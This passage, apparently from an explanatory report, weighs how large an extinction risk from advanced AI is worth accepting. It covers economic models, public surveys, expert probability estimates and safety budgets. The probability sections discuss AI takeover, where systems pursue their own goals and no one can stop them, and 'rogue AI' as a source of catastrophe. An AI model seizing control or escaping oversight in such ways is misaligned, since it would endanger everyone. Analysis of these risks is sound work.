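| 2 | Income only | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | Income and half the mortality | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | Income only | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 3 | Income and half the mortality | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI only raises incomes, the limit falls to zero as the effective rate falls to zero. At a zero rate, wellbeing in the far future counts as much as wellbeing today, so extinction would destroy an endless future of undiminished value, while AI would add only a finite amount of wellbeing.

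With ρ − b at −0.45%, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the effective rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. The world without AI, where the death rate stays at 1%, is worth about 1,234 if γ is 2. At the lower rate, the highest possible yearly wellbeing of 7 is worth 7 / 0.0005, or 14,000, so the limit is 1 − 1,234 / 14,000, or 91%.

Most of that gain comes from having more people. If society did not discount the future, these figures would imply a birth rate of 0.45%. The population would halve every 126 years without AI, but only about every 1,400 years with it. AI is so valuable in this case because it greatly slows this decline, and a higher birth rate could do the same without risking extinction.

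Jones gives another example to show that the result does not depend on a permanent change in population growth. Suppose that N people are born each year, each lives for L years, and each year of life has a wellbeing of u. With an extinction risk of δ, expected wellbeing per year is

(1 − δ) × N × L × u.

If AI doubles L, twice as many people are alive at any time, and the planner will accept a risk of up to 50%.

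A problem with this measure is that it counts years of life without regard to who lives them, so one life of 200 years is worth as much as two lives of 100. If AI doubled births instead of lifespans, and nobody lived longer or better, the formula would still accept a 50% risk of extinction. Hardly anyone would take that gamble. If lifespans doubled but births halved, perhaps because people who live longer leave less room for newcomers, the population would stay the same and the formula would accept no risk at all, even though each person would gain as many years as in Jones's version.

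But leaving out future people wouldn't lower the limit. If everyone lives to 100 and ages are evenly spread, the average person has 50 years left, and doubling lifespans raises that to 150. The break-even risk for present people is then 1 − 50/150, or 67%. These high limits depend on counting every extra year equally and assuming the alternative is never having AI. If waiting a century could reduce the risk from 50% to 10%, the undiscounted sum over a long future would clearly favour waiting, so Jones's 50% limit is compatible with Bostrom's 10 million years.

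### Rich and poor

People alive today also differ in what they stand to gain from AI, and the poor have more reason than the rich to accept the risk. The table applies Jones's second model to people who consume different amounts. The calculation assumes that AI raises everyone's growth from 2% to 10% and leaves mortality unchanged.

| Yearly consumption | Break-even risk under log utility | Break-even risk with γ = 2 |
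|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 39% | 10% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 36% | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 34% | 2.4% |
| $160,000 | 32% | 1.2% |

With γ = 2, a 5% risk would be worth taking for someone who consumes $20,000 a year but far too high for someone who consumes $80,000. No single limit on risk suits both, and an average hides the conflict between them. If rich countries decide whether to build AI, they may be too cautious for the poor, who would lose the most if development stopped.

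That argument depends on poor people receiving their share. If AI raised growth to only 3% for the person on $20,000, their limit would fall from 10% to about 3%. Poverty also makes people more willing to gamble, and aid, cheaper medicines and wider use of existing AI could reduce it without endangering anyone. Doubling that person's consumption by safer means would cut their limit from 10% to 4.9%. It would be unfair to withhold that help and then cite their need as a reason for the gamble.

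### When the people deciding like risk

The founders of AI companies are rich and have an unusual attitude to risk. According to Growiec and Prettner, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 10–25%, yet their companies continue to build AI. In Jones's model, with 10% growth and no change in mortality, someone must have a γ of about 1.5 or less to accept a 10% risk, and about 1.1 or less to accept a 25% risk.

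Other motives could explain the same behaviour. These leaders may expect AI to greatly extend life, or believe that a less careful rival would build it if they stopped. Their choices are therefore poor evidence of their γ. But Growiec and Prettner's worry about who decides does not depend on the leaders' γ, because a founder who gains wealth and influence from a successful launch has more reason to take the risk than a member of the public with the same tastes.

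Competition also favors optimists because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy. Suppose that the true risk is 10%, that five companies estimate it at 3%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 17%, and that each will launch if its own estimate is below 5%. Their average estimate is right and four of them hold back, but the company that estimated 3% launches.

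### Everyone together, or one in ten

Jones's planner is indifferent between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population. The expected death toll is about 820 million in both cases, and each person's risk of dying is 10%. If people cared only about their own survival, a government that preferred one case to the other would be acting on a preference that none of its citizens had.

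People do care about others, though, so the two risks feel different. Suppose a parent has two children. If one person in ten dies at random, the chance that all three die is 0.1%, but there is a 19% chance that the parent loses at least one child. If there is instead a 10% chance that everyone dies together, the chance that all three die is 10%, but no parent outlives a child. Someone who most wants the family to continue should prefer the separate risks, while someone who most fears bereavement might prefer the shared one.

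The case for treating the shared risk as worse is strongest when it threatens all of humanity. Losing a tenth of the population would be the deadliest disaster in history, but it would leave about as many people as there were in 2015, and they could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose example Thorstad discusses, imagined one war that kills 99% of humanity and another that kills everyone. He thought the second was many times worse, although its death toll is only slightly higher. Philosophers have argued that this is because extinction would prevent future lives, leave the projects of past and present people unfinished, and end every culture, art and science. Someone who gives no weight to future people can still accept the last two reasons.

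On the other side, the shared gamble treats everyone alike and has a 90% chance of killing nobody, whereas the alternative is certain to kill hundreds of millions and leave billions grieving. Many people who call extinction uniquely bad would still refuse to choose the certain deaths, much as they recoiled from the launch that would kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives.

When the acceptable risk is low, judging extinction to be worse than everyone's separate deaths lowers it almost in proportion. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's acceptable risk of 4.9% falls to 2.5% if extinction is twice as bad, and to 0.5% if it is ten times as bad.

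### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed

Even if everyone's gains outweighed their losses on average, a few companies might not be entitled to take the risk for them. In principle, a developer could pay people in advance for their agreement. At the income-scaled value of $1.6 million a life, a 1% risk of death would cost $16,000 a person, or $131 trillion worldwide. A 0.01% risk would still cost $1.3 trillion. People who expected to benefit might ask for less, and some would pay for the developer to go ahead. But developers don't have to pay for people's agreement, so they have little financial reason to find out what people would accept.

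Requiring everyone's consent to a risk would be too strict. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and society allows it because the danger is small and most people both cause it and benefit from it. A 5% risk of extinction is not small, and a tiny minority would impose it.

Delaying AI can also harm people, such as patients it might have cured, who have not consented to the delay. Many moral views hold that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which would count against a launch, but these views rarely treat failing to save millions as trivial.

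Haggstrom proposes requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would let both groups be heard, but children and future generations could not take part, and a majority could still endanger a minority that had refused. Even so, majority support would be a much stronger justification than a company's own estimate of the net benefit. Shulman and Thornley's standard of democratic acceptability also favors seeking public support. If a government may not impose extreme costs on citizens for the sake of a future they don't value, it should also hesitate to impose an extreme risk for benefits they don't want.

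### What the public will accept

Few surveys ask people to trade AI's benefits against its dangers. One that did questioned 933 Australians in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For an average person with 40 years left, those 20 years alone would justify up to a 33% risk of death without discounting, or about half that at a 3% discount rate. Half of the public would thus accept far less risk than the simple life-expectancy models justify.

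In the same survey, 80% supported a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. If launching advanced AI would end nearly all death, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7.6% of people, more than the 4.5-percentage-point reduction in risk. Those who favoured the delay may doubt that AI would save so many lives, or may care about more than their own survival. In addition, 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but the question included no downside, which makes it easier to agree.

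Recent American polls measure worry and support for regulation more than willingness to take risks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September after warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. It also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific benefits.

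People who worry about extinction do not necessarily make it a political priority. In a survey of 3,008 American voters in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People may think they can do nothing about extinction, or may not fully believe their own answers.

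Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) states that most Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but its own figure is 46%. These surveys also cover only the United States and Australia, which are both rich countries. By Jones's reasoning, their people have less to gain from extra income than most of those who would share the risk.

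## How likely is a catastrophe, and what if nobody knows?

Nobody can work out the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, because there are none. The published figures are personal judgments, ranging from less than 0.01% to more than 95%. They also describe different events over different periods, so two people who give the same number may still disagree.

### Estimates of different events

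The 5% and 10% that Jones cites come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports the results of a 2022 forecasting exercise that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

Two expert panels provide newer figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons.

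Two prominent safety researchers have warned about the next few years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his personal estimate in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. In November, Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He reportedly put the risk at about 10% for the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if labs fail (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

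| Who, and when | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | No limit | Median 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from any AI advance | 100 years | Median 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
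| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | By late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | A decade | Above 10% |
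| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if AI companies fail to take proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |

The researchers' answers in 2023 were inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end or disempower humanity, so the second event in the table can't be more likely than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and many probably rounded to 5% or 10%, but naming a specific cause may also have made the outcome seem more likely.

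That survey is now out of date. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, but the results had not yet come out by October 2025.

The Delphi figure of 21.5% mostly concerns much smaller losses. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of a year's world GDP and about 1/130,000 of the income-scaled price of extinction. The experts estimated at least a 10% chance of harm on this scale from 18 of the 24 risks they considered, and from five of them even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Adding these chances would count some disasters twice, because an AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

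The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was less worried about similar events. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if this happened, it would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031 for AI as a whole. That is lower than the Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is far below that study's threshold of a million. Part of the gap may arise because the Delphi study used means, which a few very high answers can raise, and also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy.

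Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. He thinks many people could well die, but his figures are not probabilities of extinction. A steady risk of 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years, so he seems to expect the danger to grow if companies don't act. He said in an interview that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

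Amodei's 10–25% estimate covers human misuse and conflict between nations as well as failures of the AI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as describing something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

### Multiplying guesses

One way to produce such a number is to break the catastrophe into steps. Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start (p₃), and that an AI with good goals later goes wrong and nobody can correct it (p₄). The probability of doom is then

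p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

The result is 19% if every step has a 50% chance and 2.7% if every step has a 25% chance, so halving the four guesses divides the result by about seven. Growiec and Prettner reproduce the superforecasters' 0.38% by setting p₁ at 20% and the others at 10%, but they chose these inputs themselves as an illustration, and other combinations would give the same total.

The estimated probability of catastrophe tends to fall as more steps are added to the chain of events leading to it, but rises when other routes to disaster are included. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of danger: malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and rogue AI. If each independently had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be over 11%.

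### Choosing a comparison

Another way to judge the risk is to look at how often similar things have happened. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used groups of comparable events, known as reference classes, to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Weighted average chance of extinction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a far more intelligent species | 6.7% | Animals may die out for reasons that don't apply to AI |
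| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | No invention has yet killed everyone, so the starting assumption matters a great deal |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | A faulty car is very different from an AI with the wrong goals |
| Today's AI systems | 0.07% | It extrapolates from much smaller incidents |
| Known threats such as asteroids | 0.005% | Asteroids do not pursue goals |

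Combining these classes in different ways gives anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070. The result for inventions depends heavily on how many past inventions are counted as threatening. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule under which, after n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 / (n + 1). That chance is 4.5% if there have been ten such inventions and 0.5% if there have been 100. The record is also biased, because people can only observe a history in which no invention has killed everyone.

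Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing comparisons that suit it. Freitas-Groff accepts that choosing comparisons takes judgment, but thinks it helps to see which ones a given estimate depends on. High estimates rely mainly on what humans have done to other species. The same method gives AI a 5–60% chance of controlling the resources people now use, so on these comparisons a takeover is much more likely than extinction.

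### Why forecasters disagree

In one project, 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

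Some people give low estimates because they expect advanced AI to take a long time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050. Others think society would respond in time. Several forecasters on the institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, a view that Growiec and Prettner call "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI".

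The panel may be underestimating the speed of progress. In a survey that opened in April 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, but on 8 May the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours. If AI keeps advancing this quickly, the panel's 10% estimate for rapid progress will be a better guide than its 2% estimate for slow progress.

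Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% when the audience of a Harvard event on the subject was asked nearly the same question as in the 2023 survey. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such events. Prediction websites have the opposite bias, because a forecaster who predicts survival can't lose points if humanity goes extinct.

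Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the question the researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. This agreement adds little evidence, since the models had probably learned from the published surveys.

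### Averaging over the disagreement

People who don't know whom to believe can still calculate an expected damage. If they think either group in the collaboration could be right, they should weight each group's probability by their confidence in it. Someone who gives the concerned group a 10% chance of being right and the sceptics 90% gets

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% = 2.1%.

That average is nearly 18 times the sceptics' figure, and about 95% of it comes from the view this person considers unlikely. If a catastrophe would do $13,100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $276 trillion, or two and a half years of world GDP. To bring the average below 0.5%, this person would have to be about 98% sure that the sceptics were right.

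Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities and takes a root. If the two groups get equal weight, the ordinary average of their estimates is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.5%. The geometric mean can work well for combining several people's noisy estimates of the same thing. But if one group is right and nobody knows which, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average.

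The average is unreliable if the weights are poorly chosen. Anyone can raise it by inventing an alarming theory and giving it a 10% chance of being true, so a theory needs some evidence before it gets that much weight.

### An experiment that would kill 120 people

The New York collider that Posner examined also led to an argument about how small a risk of extinction has to be to be acceptable. Physicists had pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space and the Moon and stars have survived them. One team concluded that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth over ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent".

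Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A second team's most cautious limit allowed for 60,000 expected deaths, and that team withdrew its reassuring description after Kent objected. Kent stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero.

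Kent then derived a limit from existing safety policy. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaled up to everyone on Earth, the same standard requires a yearly extinction risk below about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. Counting future generations too, he put the limit at 10⁻²².

Hendrycks and co-authors have proposed a looser standard, an existential risk below 0.001% per century. That is 100 million times Kent's first limit, and with today's population it allows an average of 820 deaths a year. It would still rule out building advanced AI on almost any published estimate. The researchers' median of 5% is 5,000 times the limit, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 380 times the limit.

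Proving that a system meets the standard would be very hard. To show by testing alone that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and they can't run trials in which failure means human extinction. They would have to rely on a theoretical argument, which might be wrong. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, that alone creates a 0.001% risk, which is all the standard allows. Collider physicists could at least check their theory against the Moon's survival under cosmic rays, but there is no comparable natural evidence for superintelligence.

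Both standards also leave out the benefits. An AI that prevented one in 75,000 of the world's deaths would save as many lives as the 0.001% standard allows to be lost in expectation. Kent calls this objection partly fair, but replies that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, and that people who want to take a risk for its benefits should say so openly.

### The dismal theorem

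In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected damage of a catastrophe may have no finite value. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing, which is true in the standard formula whenever γ is above zero. The second is that the probability of a loss shrinks slowly as the size of the loss grows, which statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman derived the fat tail from the fact that people have only a limited number of past observations, so they can't rule out that the future will vary much more than the past did.

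Suppose there is a 10% chance that consumption falls to half of today's level, a 5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 2.5% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. With γ = 2, an extra dollar in those cases is worth 4, 16 and 64 times as much as it is today. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. The figure doubles at each step, so the sum is infinite. If the probabilities fell tenfold at each step instead, the figures would be 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, and the sum would be about 0.67.

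William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that these conditions are very restrictive. The infinite result depends on how people value consumption close to zero, which we have no evidence about, and it implies spending any amount to avoid the tiniest chance of ruin. He also argued that society can learn about a danger and change course. This argument is weaker for AI, because a fatal launch might come without warning.

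But the theorem doesn't make extinction infinitely bad either. In Jones's model, death counts as zero, so the most an average American can lose by dying is a wellbeing of 6 for each remaining year. The loss could be infinite only if people survived in worse and worse poverty. Weitzman himself used a value for human life to limit the possible loss. His more modest point, that the best guess can leave out much of the expected damage when evidence is scarce, still applies to AI.

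### Precaution without probabilities

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, defends maximin only under three conditions. People must have no reliable probabilities, the other options must have unacceptable outcomes, and people must care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The third condition may be true of a healthy person who is content with life, but not of a patient whom AI might save.

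Sunstein's exception for catastrophes is narrower than maximin because he also considers what precautions cost and what new dangers they create. He rejects stricter versions of the precautionary principle because he thinks they forbid every option. Building AI might kill everyone, but never building it might leave humanity without a defence against a deadly pandemic. If both choices could end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either one.

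Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a duty to regulate AI under the human right to life, even though nobody knows the size of the risk. But patients whom AI might help treat also have a right to life, as do the possible victims of other disasters it might prevent. The argument is therefore stronger for precautions that would sacrifice few of these lives, such as safety testing, than for a permanent ban.

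In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in which people calculate the expected value of each option at both ends of a range of plausible probabilities, then choose the option with the best worst result. In the invented world from earlier, never building AI is worth 900 units. Building it is worth 999 if the risk is 0.12% and 800 if the risk is 20%, so the cautious choice is not to build. If other dangers could reduce the value of a world without AI to 750, the cautious choice is to build. This rule still uses what people know about the probabilities, but the result depends heavily on who sets the ends of the range.

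### Tiny probabilities and speculative gains

Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss also invites manipulation. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger promises an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. However little you trust the stranger, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Similarly, a campaigner could justify almost any policy by claiming it has a minute chance of saving the vast number of future lives in Bostrom's estimate.

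Ignoring every probability below some threshold would stop this, but it would also ignore small risks that add up. If the threshold were one in a million, 10,000 separate launches could each pass and together carry a 1% risk of extinction. A regulator would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each launch.

The objection is strong against Kent's 10⁻²² and against infinite losses, but much weaker against the usual estimates for AI. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is about 1 in 800. Freitas-Groff likewise concludes that the risk implied by his reference classes is too high for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to hold.

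Anyone who counts improbable losses also has to count improbable gains. Kent accepts that a physics experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many future lives, and that the chance of this may not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. For superintelligence, the improbable gains that could matter most are much longer lives and protection from other disasters, because extra wealth has limited value if γ is above 1.

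The same symmetry applies to future generations. Suppose AI has a probability p of destroying humanity's long future, and humanity would lose that future without AI with probability s. If the only choice is to build AI now or never, and only the long future matters, building is better whenever p is below s. The number of future lives cancels out, so increasing it doesn't change the comparison. Thousands of researchers and several forecasting panels have now estimated p, but s needs the same scrutiny, including the chance that humanity would still have a long future without superintelligence.

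## If AI is built anyway, how much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

If AI will be built anyway, halving its benefits hardly changes the value of reducing its risk, though it can reverse the decision whether to build AI in the first place. In the earlier hypothetical world, a good outcome is worth 1,000 units and extinction is worth nothing, so cutting the risk from 5% to 4% is worth 10 units. If AI's benefit were 50 units instead of 100, the same cut would still be worth 9.5 units, but the break-even risk for building AI would fall from 10% to about 5%.

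Setting a safety budget therefore requires estimates of what survival is worth, what the spending costs and how much it lowers the risk, but not a forecast of growth rates or cures. The reduction in risk is by far the hardest of these to estimate.

### Jones's spending rule

Jones assumes that the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and that people can give up income before then to reduce it. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much wellbeing as it adds in safety. If s is the share of income they spend, the rule is

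s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously uses 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption. For an average American, this is $10 million divided by consumption of $56,000 a year, or about 180. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and the value of life (0.01 × 1% × 180) gives spending of 1.8% of GDP.

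Jones's full model replaces the fixed effectiveness of spending with a curve. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, leaving 0.75%. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Because these inputs are guesses, he also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending. In the baseline, optimal spending would fall to zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were only a fifth as effective.

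The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, but it extends the period of danger from the next decade to the next "decade or two". Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports the same model results, with optimal spending averaging about 8% of GDP and equal to zero in a third of runs.

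### A bill larger than the benefit

The baseline result fails a simple check. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each American. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each of them about $134,000 but remove only a third of the risk, a reduction worth about $33,000.

The mismatch comes from the formulas in the March 2025 paper, which include ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating the cost. Counting the full cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend each year for ten years.

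| Assumptions | Jones's formula | With all ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 1% risk, also counting a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

Jones gives the first three results in the middle column, and the other two come from applying his formula to higher risks. When the full cost is counted and the other baseline assumptions stay the same, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. In more than four in five of his simulations, the best amount to spend would be zero. The amount given by the simple rule also falls, from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year for the United States.

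Very large budgets can still be justified. Jones chose a 1% risk as a cautious figure. At 5%, the median AI researcher's answer in one version of the survey, the corrected model gives an optimal budget of 8.3% of GDP a year. His curve also gives a low estimate of what small budgets achieve, with the first $10 billion lowering a 1% risk by only about 1 in 900,000. The field has spent little so far, so it may have cheap discoveries left to make. If the first billions achieve more than the curve predicts, some spending is worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

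### What the money has to achieve

We can calculate how much a given sum would have to reduce the risk to be worth spending, without guessing how the risk falls as spending rises. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion. Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, which would be worth spending if it cut the risk by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000. In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending $100 billion was straightforward to justify. To be worth spending, that sum would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 34,000.

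Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for their measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even at their most cautious valuation, that reduction is worth $646 billion, or about $1.60 for every dollar spent. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth more than it costs even without counting anyone born later.

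Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. Combined with the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, that reduction raises the benefit to $8.05 trillion, about 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is Shulman and Thornley's judgment, though. They claim that, across a large set of imagined worlds that fit what we know about our own, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, such as monitoring waterways for new pathogens, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so we can learn little from the result about AI spending alone. At the same cautious prices, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

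A policy that gave full weight to future generations would demand more than voters would accept. Shulman and Thornley give the examples of paying scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and building underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for such projects. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, which is plausible if the cheapest measures achieve most of the possible reduction. They would add refuges and similar projects only when citizens were willing to pay for them.

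### Giving up seven-eighths of consumption

Growiec and Prettner calculate that people would give up as much as 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, assuming log utility, 3% discounting and 30% growth.

Giving up seven-eighths of consumption is less absurd than it sounds, because growth of 30% a year makes up for the cut in about seven years. People would reach every future standard of living about seven years late, which many might accept to avoid a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies.

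But people would have to start paying before the growth arrived. The average American's consumption would fall from $56,000 a year to $7,000, and many people in poorer countries could not survive on an eighth of what they consume now. The model assumes that consumption stays above the minimum needed to survive, but it tracks only an average person, so it doesn't show who would fall below that minimum.

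The size of the payment also depends on growth that continues forever. Growiec and Prettner's formulas imply that people would give up a share of

1 − e^(−p × (v + g/ρ)),

where p is the risk, v the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g the growth rate and ρ the discount rate. In their case v is about 11 and g/ρ is 10. Using Jones's value of 6 for v reduces the payment from 87.5% to 80%. If growth also stayed at 1.75%, it would fall to 48%.

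Yann LeCun puts the total risk of extinction from AI below 0.01%. By the formula above, removing a 0.01% risk is worth only about 0.2% of consumption. Growiec and Prettner say that even LeCun's estimate would justify paying at least 10% of consumption a year, but their calculation assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of later extinction.

All of these figures are the most people should pay to eliminate the risk completely, which nobody can do. A budget has to be based on the smaller reduction in risk that the money can buy.

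### What the world spends now

The figures for actual spending are old. In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner cited an estimate of $50 million for 2020 and a count of about 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022, but gave no total for 2025 or 2026. Jones gave none either when he told Gilson in January 2026 that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

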